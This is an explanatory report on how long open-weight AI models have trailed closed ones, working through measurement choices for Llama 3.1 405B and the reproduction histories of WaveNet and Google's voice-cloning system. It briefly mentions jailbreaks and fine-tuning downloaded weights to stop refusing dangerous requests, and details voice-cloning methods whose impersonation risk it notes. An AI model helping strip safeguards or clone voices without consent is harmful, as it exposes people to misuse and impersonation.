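# How long open AI models have lagged behind closed ones: WaveNet, voice cloning, GPT-3 and later cases

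## What counts as closed, open and comparable, and how is the lag counted?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can at most send it requests or look at samples of its output. Many abilities appeared first in a closed model and later in an open-weight one, including fluent writing and the natural-sounding synthetic speech that the laboratory DeepMind demonstrated in 2016 with its WaveNet system. The lag is the time between the two appearances. Published figures for it range from about two months to nearly two years, and two figures for the same model differ by 14 months.

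The lag matters to governments because, while it lasts, only a handful of firms have a new ability. Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told Time in 2024 that regulators could worry less about open models if the gap were widening, since anything new would appear in closed models first. If the gap were narrowing, she said, they would have to think about regulating open development, which has "no central, regulatable entity" behind it.

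### What the holder of the weights can do

A modern AI model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training sets. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, until the results are right often enough. The weights store what the model has learned. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B*. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

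Anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking permission or being monitored. They can also keep it permanently and train it further, for example to read medical records better or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

An API is the online interface through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's machines and receive only its answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for regulating access to advanced models, this arrangement lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor use, and withdraw access. Some developers also sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) through the API, but customers don't receive the altered weights. Users keep finding "jailbreaks" that get past a model's safeguards, but a developer who learns of one can fix it for every customer at once.

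A developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. Meta's terms for Llama forbid military use, but Chinese research institutions with links to the People's Liberation Army built a military tool on an old Llama model, according to a Reuters report cited by Time.

### Degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release describes a path over time, usually with smaller versions released first and larger ones later, so a model on that path may be at any of the other levels on a given day.

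For the most closed models, the developer publishes only a paper and perhaps some samples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Google's Flamingo as its example of a model that users cannot interact with. Outsiders have only the developer's own results and chosen samples, so they cannot run a fair comparison. Any later claim that an open model has "matched" such a system rests on published numbers or on looking at or listening to samples. With API access, anyone who pays can run that comparison by putting the same questions to both models.

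The next category is gated weights, which the developer gives only to applicants it approves, typically researchers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) excludes these from what people generally call "open-source", which starts with weights that can be downloaded without approval. But every approved applicant has a complete copy of the gated weights, and any one of them could make it public, carelessly or deliberately.

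The next level after gated access is weights that anyone can download, as with DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Some licences forbid commercial use and others forbid particular purposes, but anyone who has the file can ignore them. The most open releases also include the training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for the term "open source", published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the code and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. Llama doesn't meet even this standard, and Meta rejects the definition. Access to the data helps anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. For example, critics could search the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 for bias and copyrighted pictures.

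Published code without trained weights does not fit naturally into this order. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) grades code and data as separate components, because a developer can release one and withhold another. The proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describe a similar approach by the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF. Someone who has only the code can build the network, but its weights will be random until they get data and train it.

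How much that matters depends on how much computation the training run takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take a single chip running 400 trillion operations a second about 3,000 years. But a university group may be able to train a small speech model on hardware it already owns, and then good code is most of what it needs to produce a working model.

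### The three choices behind a lag

The lag is a subtraction:

lag = date when an open-weight model matches the closed one − date when the closed one first had the ability

Both dates involve a choice, and so does the word "matches".

The lag can be counted from the day a laboratory finishes training a model, announces it or opens it to the public, if it ever does. These dates can be months apart. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3 spread, dates DeepMind's model Gopher to December 2020, when DeepMind produced it. Epoch AI lists Gopher as unreleased and uses its publication date, 8 December 2021, about a year later. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to customers on 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

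The announcement date is often the only usable one for older systems that the public never used. Recent counts tend to start from public access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) acknowledges a drawback of this method, which is that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lag can be counted to the release of code, the release of gated weights or a free download. Gated weights are the right end point for someone asking when outside scientists could study a capability. For someone worried about misuse, gated weights are too early, because no developer would approve access for the people who cause that worry. The count can also continue after release. Raschka puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The second figure is larger because another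 29 days had passed. It is the age, on 3 December, of the level the best open-weight model had reached.

The hardest part is deciding when an open model is comparable to a closed one. Size is the easiest thing to check, but it is a poor guide to capability. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, has about a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but scores within two points of it (127.53 against 129.05) on Epoch AI's general index of capability.

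A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, is a better measure, but the lag it shows depends on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions, or similar ones, end up in training data. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity for October 2026, compared with 4 months on the general index for May 2026. Some benchmark questions are simply wrong. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several well-known benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

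An index pools many benchmarks into one score, which evens out the quirks of any single test but hides which abilities differ. On the Arena website, visitors instead compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. By that measure, the best closed model led the best open one by only 0.5% in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Three months later, an Epoch AI report, covered by Time, put open models about a year behind. Both findings can be true because a lead in votes doesn't measure time. When the frontier (the best performance of any publicly known model) moves slowly, a tiny difference in quality can take a long time to close.

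### One model, two lags

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much these choices can change the measured lag. Meta released it on 23 July 2024 as "the first frontier-level open source AI model". In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer and blogger Willison quoted that phrase with approval and judged the model competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

According to Time, Epoch AI's 2024 report found that the Llama model released on 23 July 2024 took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The exact gap between the two releases is 497 days. Raschka's figure for the same Llama model is 71 days, which matches the gap between its release and that of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024.

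Neither count contains a slip. Epoch AI fixed a closed model and asked how long an open one took to reach it. Raschka fixes an open model and looks back for the earliest publicly available closed model with at least the same score. The two methods agree if the open model lands exactly on the old level. Llama landed somewhat above it, as the current scores from Epoch AI show:

| Model | Release | Score (range of uncertainty) | Days before Llama 3.1 405B |
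|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 (121.50–133.96) | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 126.97 (124.33–131.88) | 141 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 April 2024 | 127.64 (125.16–132.30) | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 (126.30–134.14) | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 (127.56–135.64) | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 (126.47–133.63) | – |

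The lag ranges from 33 to 497 days across the roughly four points between the top of the list and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year before Claude 3 Opus overtook it, which explains the big jump in the lag. Under Raschka's rule, an open model released in July 2024 would therefore have been at least 497 days behind on this index if it scored just below GPT-4, but only 141 days behind if it scored just above.

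The scores are far too imprecise for small differences to be meaningful. Llama's range of uncertainty is over seven points wide, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Read strictly, the table gives a lag of 33 days, because GPT-4o falls 0.14 points short of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the first closed model to reach Llama's score. On Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, which gives whole numbers, Llama and GPT-4o tie at 128 and the lag is again 71 days.

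The 71 days may also be a minimum, because Raschka's series starts in May 2024, the month GPT-4o was released, and Raschka does not state how far back the search went. If the data contained no older closed models, the method could not have found a match earlier than GPT-4o. Epoch AI's central scores suggest that this makes no difference, since no closed model in the table from before May 2024 reaches Llama's level.

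A different index gives a longer minimum lag for Llama 3.1 405B. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) applied the same look-back rule to the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, outscored every earlier open model but only equalled Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus therefore also beat Llama 3.1 405B, which makes Llama's lag at least 141 days. But yaroslavvb warns that the index uses today's hard tests, on which the oldest models all score near the bottom in a rather random order. Raschka used the same firm's Progress Index, which is better suited to this comparison because it was designed for models released years apart. "At least 71 days" is probably the safest figure to quote.

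SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, reached a result even less favorable to open models. On its average of four benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4. GPT-4o had no open equal until DeepSeek V3, seven months after GPT-4o's release, and calling them equal is somewhat generous, since DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

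The 16-month count is the right kind of measure for how long an ability stays closed, because it starts when the ability first appeared. Its end date is slightly uncertain, because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index 46 days before Llama did. The 71-day count measures how far Meta trailed its rivals in the summer of 2024.

### Three routes to an open model

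All of this assumes that a rival is the one that catches up. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists open publication, replication, theft and leaks among the ways AI models and know-how spread. For a model's weights, these amount to three routes.

One route is the independent match, in which another developer trains a model that reaches the closed system's level, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B. Sometimes the other developer deliberately copies the original's design and size, and the match is then a replication. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities counts 23 months between GPT-3's publication and its release. A match still counts as independent if the other developer has read the original developer's papers, as is usual, or has trained its model on the closed model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

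The original developer can also publish the model it first held back (a same-model release), as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Or the weights can get out without permission because someone steals them or a recipient passes them on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

A same-model release or a complete leak requires no benchmark comparison, because the weights are identical and only the dates can be disputed. But the length of such a lag depends on a developer's decision or a security lapse. It doesn't measure how fast competitors can build the same thing, so averaging it with the lags of independent matches would produce a number with no clear meaning.

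## How soon could outsiders reproduce WaveNet?

WaveNet is a neural network that generates speech directly as a sound wave. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced it on 8 September 2016 with a description and audio samples, but did not release the trained network. An open project to rebuild it began within four days. A trained open network that could do WaveNet's part in turning text into speech appeared about 17 months after the announcement, and a complete open system that could read a written sentence aloud appeared after about 20.

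### How WaveNet makes a sound wave

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that measure the sound wave at regular intervals. The original WaveNet produced 16,000 samples for each second of speech. Most earlier systems avoided working sample by sample. Concatenative systems joined short fragments of one speaker's recordings, which made the voice hard to change (van den Oord and Dieleman, 2016, *WaveNet*). Parametric systems predicted a compact description of the sound, which a program called a vocoder turned into a waveform. These systems were more flexible but sounded less natural.

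WaveNet predicts the samples one at a time. In the technical paper, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, write the probability of a whole waveform as a product with one factor per sample:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one sample given all the samples before it. Training adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the sample that came next in a recording. To generate speech, the program draws the next value at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the waveform and runs the network again.

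A standard recording allows 65,536 different values for each sample, and calculating that many probabilities 16,000 times per second of speech would be very expensive. The DeepMind team cut the number to 256 with mu-law coding, a telephone standard. It first rescales each sample x, which lies between −1 and 1:

f(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

It then rounds the result to one of 256 levels. Because of the logarithm, more of these levels cover quiet sounds. Samples within 1% of silence get about 58 levels, compared with two or three if the levels were equally spaced.

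The network itself consists of layers of convolutions. A convolution is a small calculation repeated at every position along the waveform, and each one in WaveNet combines two values from the layer below. The convolutions are causal, which means that they use only present and past values. If the two values were always neighbours, ten layers would cover only 11 samples. WaveNet therefore spaces them further apart in each layer: 1 step in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on up to 512 in the tenth. This spacing is the dilation. The stretch of sound that can influence one prediction, known as the receptive field, is then

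1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples

or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. Without dilation, it would take 1,023 layers to cover the same stretch. WaveNet stacks several of these ten-layer blocks, and the version that DeepMind used for reading text had a receptive field of 240 milliseconds.

A network trained on sound alone produces babble that mixes real words with invented ones. To control the words, the DeepMind team gave the network a second input derived from the text. Every 5 milliseconds, this input specified features such as the current speech sound, the stress on the syllable and the position in the phrase. Separate models predicted how long each sound should last and how the pitch should move.

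Another input, which stayed the same throughout a clip, specified the speaker. This let a single network produce any of the 109 voices in its training data, though copying a new person's voice from a short recording is a different problem.

### DeepMind's listening tests

For the text-to-speech tests, DeepMind trained WaveNet on the recordings used to build Google's existing voices, which comprised 24.6 hours of American English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin, each from a professional speaker. It compared WaveNet with a concatenative and a parametric system built from the same recordings.

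Paid native speakers rated single clips for naturalness from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which system had made them. The clips covered 100 sentences absent from the training data, and eight people rated each clip. The team discarded the roughly 40% of ratings that came from listeners without headphones. The mean scores were:

| | American English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
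| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed 51% of the gap between the best older system and human speech in English, and 69% in Mandarin. In a second test, listeners heard the same sentence from two systems and said which, if either, they preferred. In English, they preferred WaveNet in 49.3% of comparisons and the concatenative system in 20.1%. The preference for WaveNet was weaker in Mandarin, where listeners chose it in 29.3% of comparisons, chose the parametric system in 12.5%, and had no preference in the other 58.2%.

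The winning version of WaveNet depended on the separate pitch model. When van den Oord and colleagues left out the pitch input, the Mandarin WaveNet only tied with the parametric system (23.3% to 25.0%). Outsiders therefore needed a pitch model as well as the WaveNet network to reproduce the published result.

### Code within four days

The WaveNet paper is dated 12 September 2016. A programmer with the username ibab created a GitHub project called tensorflow-wavenet the same day. The project was created at 13:50 UTC, according to *A TensorFlow implementation of DeepMind's WaveNet paper*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, though working code may have come later. The username matches the Google address of Igor Babuschkin, who co-wrote DeepMind's next WaveNet paper in 2017, so the first person to rebuild WaveNet in public may have later worked on it at DeepMind.

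Users have to train the network themselves because the project comes without weights. Its developers mainly used VCTK, a public collection of recordings that DeepMind had used for its babbling experiment. Users can choose which VCTK speaker to imitate, but not the words, and the instructions still list control over "what speech is generated" as a missing feature. Outsiders could therefore use the code to attempt DeepMind's babbling experiment on the same data, but not the text-to-speech experiment that had made WaveNet famous.

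To reproduce WaveNet's text-to-speech results, outsiders would have needed other recordings as well as text control, because Google's English and Mandarin recordings were private. The public VCTK dataset has 44 hours of speech, but only about 24 minutes per speaker, while Google's English data has 24.6 hours from one speaker.

The paper also did not give the number of layers, and a reader couldn't work it out from the 240-millisecond receptive field, because three of the ten-layer blocks cover 192 milliseconds and four cover 256. DeepMind published a full set of layer sizes 14 months later, for an improved version, in *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017). Tsiaras was still filling in "some of the missing details" in a university lecture on rebuilding the network, *An implementation of WaveNet* (2023).

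### From code to a voice

By May 2018 there were at least eight open versions of WaveNet on GitHub. Yamamoto, a software engineer at the Japanese company LINE, listed them in a talk titled *WaveNet* (2018) and complained that many could not take text-related input, which made them unusable for text-to-speech. One exception was a WaveNet that worked as a vocoder, for which Hayashi at Nagoya University published code, following research papers from 2017.

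Google itself then made WaveNet easier to reproduce. On 19 December 2017, in *Tacotron 2*, Shen and Pang (2017) announced a system that needed no hand-designed description of the text. WaveNet's original inputs had required elaborate text-analysis software and a pronunciation dictionary, according to the new system's technical paper, *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017).

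Tacotron 2 replaces these with a second neural network, which reads the letters of a sentence and predicts a mel spectrogram. This is a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 12.5 milliseconds. A modified WaveNet, the vocoder, then turns the chart into sound. Software can convert any recording into such a chart, so outsiders needed only recordings and their transcripts to train both parts.

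On Google's test sentences, which resembled the training data, Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for the professional recordings and 4.34 for a WaveNet with the older kind of input. On 37 news headlines, however, Tacotron 2 and that WaveNet practically tied, at 4.15 and 4.14. Even a tie meant that outsiders could skip the specialist text analysis without losing quality.

Yamamoto started an open project, wavenet_vocoder, on 27 December 2017, eight days after Google's announcement. The Google team had trained its vocoder on 32 graphics processors, and Yamamoto wanted to show that this was unnecessary. A single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, was enough. Training took about two days for a version with 256 sound levels and about two weeks for one with finer resolution.

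The project's page on Ecosyste.ms links to two sets of trained weights. Their file names are dated 12 February 2018, for a multi-speaker model, and 10 May 2018, for a model trained on LJSpeech, a public-domain collection of 24 hours of speech by a single reader. If the February file went online promptly, the lag for a trained vocoder is 522 days, or about 17 months. The lag would be shorter if a less well-known project released weights earlier.

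A vocoder alone cannot read text, according to the project page. By 14 May 2018 Yamamoto had a demonstration that joined an open Tacotron 2 to the vocoder, and the page links to an online notebook where anyone can run it. The lag for a complete text-to-speech system was therefore about 613 days, or 20 months, from WaveNet's announcement, and 146 days, or just under five months, from Tacotron 2's. The longer figure is better for judging how long Google had this kind of speech to itself, while the shorter one measures how fast outsiders could copy a published design once it no longer required specialist knowledge of language.

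In the meantime, people could pay to use a closed system. Google began selling WaveNet voices through an API in March 2018, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches More Realistic Text-To-Speech Service Powered By DeepMind's AI*.

### Why generation was slow, and how it became fast

Yamamoto described the open WaveNet as "super slow, but quality is amazing". Training is efficient because the recording already exists, so the computer can process all its samples at once. During generation, it has to finish each sample before it can start the next. Van den Oord and colleagues measured the original design at only 172 samples per second on an NVIDIA data-centre chip, even when it stored and reused earlier calculations. At that rate, one second of speech at 24,000 samples per second would take about 140 seconds to generate.

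This had delayed Google too. WaveNet did not reach the Google Assistant until 4 October 2017, 13 months after its announcement. The new version needed only 50 milliseconds to make a second of speech, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017).

The new version, parallel WaveNet, starts with a full-length sequence of random noise and reshapes all of it into speech at once. DeepMind trained it by distillation from an ordinary WaveNet. The fast network (the "student") generates a clip, and the slow network (the "teacher") calculates how probable each sample in the clip is. The teacher can do this quickly because the clip already exists. Training then adjusts the student to make its clips more probable, while a second term in the formula rewards variety. Without that term, the student would settle on the single most probable sound, which is not good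 speech. The team also needed other corrections, including one that stopped the student from drifting into whispering.

Outsiders found this recipe hard to copy. Parallel WaveNet was still on Yamamoto's to-do list in May 2018. In *WaveGlow*, Prenger, Valle and Catanzaro (2018) of the chip maker NVIDIA called such methods hard to reproduce because training so often failed. In April 2019, Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019) were still working on the loss of quality that occurred without the extra corrections, in *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation*.

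NVIDIA's WaveGlow needs no teacher. It is a chain of reversible steps between speech and noise. Each step splits the values into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and uses it, together with the spectrogram, to calculate a scale s and a shift t for the other half:

b′ = s × b + t

Since a is unchanged, the program can recalculate s and t and undo the step with b = (b′ − t) / s. During training, the chain turns recordings into noise, and the program adjusts its weights to make the recordings as probable as possible. To generate speech, the program runs the chain backwards from noise, calculating all the samples in parallel. WaveGlow produced about 520,000 samples per second. In the same comparison, Yamamoto's older WaveNet program produced 110, so it would need over half an hour to generate a ten-second clip.

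NVIDIA published code for Tacotron 2 on 3 May 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Tacotron 2*. An early copy of the *Tacotron 2* instructions shows that its first demonstration used Griffin-Lim, an older method of turning spectrograms into sound without a neural network. The project's GitHub history, under *Tacotron 2*, shows that WaveGlow was added on 27 November 2018. This was 27 months after WaveNet's announcement and nearly 14 months after WaveNet's fast version reached the Google Assistant. Trained weights for both Tacotron 2 and WaveGlow are now available through PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, and a few lines of code can turn text into an audio file.

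### How good were the open voices?

The WaveGlow paper includes a listening test of the open vocoders. Listeners who had passed a hearing test rated clips based on LJSpeech for pleasantness, again from 1 to 5. The vocoders worked from spectrograms of real recordings, so the test did not cover the harder job of predicting a spectrogram from text. Shen and colleagues had tested Google's vocoder in the same way, which allows a rough comparison:

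| Vocoder, given spectrograms of real speech | Score | Score of the real recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's modified WaveNet | 4.52 | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| Yamamoto's open WaveNet | 3.89 | 4.27 | 0.39 |
| NVIDIA's WaveGlow | 3.96 | 4.27 | 0.31 |

The two tests used different listeners, recordings and questions, so their scores cannot be compared directly. The gaps within each test are a better guide, and they suggest that the open vocoders were clearly worse than Google's. The difference between the two open vocoders is too small to mean much, since each score has a margin of error of about 0.13.

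Griffin-Lim's score of 3.82 in the NVIDIA test is harder to explain. It was almost as high as the open WaveNet's, whereas in Google's tests WaveNet beat Griffin-Lim by more than half a point. One reason may be that Prenger and colleagues gave Griffin-Lim the full spectrogram of a real recording, while Google's version worked from a predicted one. The open WaveNet may also have lacked much of the original's advantage, or the listeners may not have been sensitive enough to tell the methods apart.

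No such comparison exists for complete systems. Yamamoto (2018), in *An attempt to reproduce WaveNet-based text-to-speech synthesis*, played clips from an open Tacotron 2 alongside Google's in June 2018, but the slides include no ratings. Part of any difference would have come from the training data. The LJSpeech reader recorded at home on a laptop, and NVIDIA's listeners rated even these real recordings only 4.27, so a perfect copy of that voice might still have sounded worse than Google's.

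## How long did voice cloning stay with the laboratories that first showed it?

A voice-cloning system reads any text aloud in a particular person's voice, using only a short recording of that person. WaveNet could not do this. In June 2018, Google described a system that needed only about five seconds of speech, but it did not publish the code. A master's student in Belgium rebuilt the system in about a year, but an open model of similar quality may have taken up to three and a half years.

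In January 2023 Microsoft announced VALL-E, a closed voice-cloning model. Its researchers compared it with YourTTS, which they considered the best existing system and which anyone could already download. VALL-E imitated voices much better, so a closed model took the lead in quality from an open one, years after voice cloning had become public.

### Three early demonstrations

Adobe showed a prototype called VoCo at its MAX event in early November 2016. It needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech, according to The Next Web's *Adobe’s upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone’s voice* (2016). The user edited a transcript of the recording, and VoCo changed the audio to match, even if the user typed a word the speaker had never said.

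VoCo worked much like the older concatenative systems. *Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017) explains that the program first generated the edited sentence in a robotic stock voice, as a guide to timing and emphasis. It then searched the real recording for fragments of sound that fitted the guide and joined smoothly. In a listening test, people mistook the automatic edits for real recordings more than 60% of the time. But most of what they heard was real, because VoCo only added or replaced words in a genuine recording. In 2017 the developers, from Princeton University and Adobe, were still working on longer phrases and whole sentences.

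Adobe called VoCo a research project and not yet a product, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), and never released it.

Lyrebird, a start-up founded by three doctoral students in Montreal, needed only one minute of speech to copy a voice. It announced its system on 24 April 2017 and promised an API, according to The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice* (2017). Its samples imitated Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, the speech researcher Timo Baumann noticed buzzing, a slight robotic quality and a lack of breathing sounds, and thought convincing real-time copies were still a few years away.

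Lyrebird's public test version, which let people create a digital copy of their own voice, dates from 7 September 2017, according to Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* page. Jose Sotelo, one of the founders, told KQED that making the technology public would reduce the harm, because people who know that fakes exist are more likely to doubt a recording. Lyrebird made the technology public by letting people use it, which did not require releasing the model's weights.

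The audio-editing company Descript bought Lyrebird in September 2019. *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* (2019) reported that the public demonstration seemed to have disappeared. Descript used the technology in Overdub, a feature it introduced on 18 September and at first limited to the user's own voice (Descript, 2019). Public access to this cloning system had therefore narrowed over two years.

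The third demonstration came from the Chinese company Baidu in February 2018. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, published their method in detail, along with audio samples. They started with a model that had learned to speak in many voices:

speech = f(text; W, e)

Here W stands for the weights that all the voices share, and e is a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes one voice. To add a new voice, the program has to find a suitable e, and it may also adjust W. The Baidu team compared three ways of doing this:

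| Method | Input | Time to clone a voice | Numbers stored per voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust e by further training | Speech and transcript | About 8 hours | 128 |
| Adjust e and W by further training | Speech and transcript | 0.5–5 minutes | About 25 million |
| Let a second network estimate e | Speech only | 1.5–3.5 seconds | 512 |

Further training gave slightly better copies, but the second network was much faster, needed no transcript, and worked for any new speaker without retraining. Google built its system on the same idea.

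### How Google's system copies a voice

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a system now usually called SV2TTS. Google trained the system's three networks separately.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into an embedding of 256 numbers. Google trained it on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. This training needs no transcripts and works with background noise, so Google could use 36 million short recordings of 18,000 Americans from its voice-search service.

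Jemine (2019), in *Real-time Voice Cloning*, the thesis of the student who rebuilt the system, explains the training step by step. The program takes ten recordings from each of 64 people and calculates an embedding e for each recording. It also calculates an average embedding c for each person. It then scores how well a recording fits each person k:

score(k) = w × cos(e, cₖ) + b

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The numbers w and b are set by training. A standard formula turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

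p(k) = exp(score(k)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(64))]

Training adjusts the encoder to raise the probability of the right speaker. This moves its outputs for recordings of the same voice closer together and its outputs for different voices further apart. When the program compares a recording with its own speaker's average, it leaves that recording out of the average, because including it would make the right answer too easy to find.

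The synthesizer is the part of Tacotron 2 that turns text into a mel spectrogram. Jia and colleagues changed it to receive the speaker's embedding at every step, along with the text, so that it learns to produce the spectrogram of a given sentence in a given voice. Training it requires transcribed speech, and the Google team used two public collections, VCTK and LibriSpeech. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, and the team used 436 hours of it, from 1,172 speakers.

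The vocoder, a WaveNet, turns the spectrogram into sound. It does not receive the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the details that distinguish one voice from another.

### How close were Google's copies?

Listeners rated the speech from 1 to 5, once for naturalness and once for similarity to a real recording of the same person. None of the speakers in this table were in the data that Google used to train the system, and each cloned voice came from about five seconds of speech:

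| | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the cloned voice | 4.20 | 4.12 |
| Naturalness of real recordings | 4.49 | 4.42 |
| Similarity of the cloned voice | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Similarity of two real recordings of one person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Similarity of two different people of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |

The copies sounded fairly natural, but their likeness to the real speakers was much weaker. On a scale where a stranger of the same gender scores 0% and the real person scores 100%, the clones scored 43% on VCTK and 48% on LibriSpeech. Jia and colleagues found that the system captured gender and pitch but lost finer features of a person's way of speaking. It also failed to transfer accents, which lowered the VCTK score because most VCTK speakers are British and the encoder was trained only on North American accents.

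A longer recording did not help much. On VCTK, similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three seconds, then fell to 3.18 with ten. The number of speakers in the training data mattered more. A synthesizer trained on only 98 VCTK speakers scored 1.82 when it imitated LibriSpeech speakers, no higher than the score for a different speaker of the same gender.

Jia and colleagues warned that people could use the system to impersonate others without their consent. They also tested whether software could tell the clones from the real speakers. When the software was set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject voices at the same rate, that rate (the equal error rate) was 2.86%. They concluded that the clones resembled the real speakers but would not be mistaken for them.

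### One student's reproduction

In May 2019, Corentin Jemine, a data science student at the University of Liège, knew of no public version of Google's voice-cloning method, SV2TTS. According to Ecosyste.ms, Jemine's GitHub project was created on 26 May 2019, just under a year after Google's paper. The working system probably came later, since Jemine's thesis describes the repository as about to open and the vocoder as unfinished. The software now downloads the trained weights automatically, so people can use it without training a model.

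Jemine wrote a new speaker encoder but adapted the other two parts from open projects. The synthesizer came from an open copy of Tacotron 2. A programmer with the username fatchord had written the vocoder, a version of WaveRNN, which was a faster successor to WaveNet. Jemine also built a graphical interface in which users could record themselves, type a sentence and hear the result.

The thesis shows why one student could do so much. Google had published the design, and other programmers had already written and debugged most of the code. The three networks could be trained separately, on different data, and all the data Jemine used were public. Training the synthesizer took four graphics processors, and the university had a cluster of them. Quan Wang, one of the Google researchers, also answered Jemine's questions.

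Google's voice-search recordings were the one important ingredient that Jemine could not get. Jia and colleagues had measured how much they mattered by training the encoder on public data instead and testing the resulting clones on LibriSpeech:

| Data for the speaker encoder | Speakers | Naturalness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, cleaner half | 1,200 | 3.73 | 2.23 |
| LibriSpeech, noisier half | 1,200 | 3.60 | 2.27 |
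| Noisier half and VoxCeleb1 | 2,400 | 3.83 | 2.43 |
| Noisier half, VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2 | 8,400 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Google's voice-search recordings | 18,000 | 4.12 | 3.03 |

VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2 are collections of celebrity speech from YouTube. Jemine chose the combination with 8,400 speakers, with which Google had achieved a similarity of 2.54. That is 28% of the way from a stranger's voice to the real person's, compared with 48% for Google's best version. Jemine's own result may have been lower still, because Jemine used a smaller encoder and trained it for one million steps, compared with Google's 50 million.

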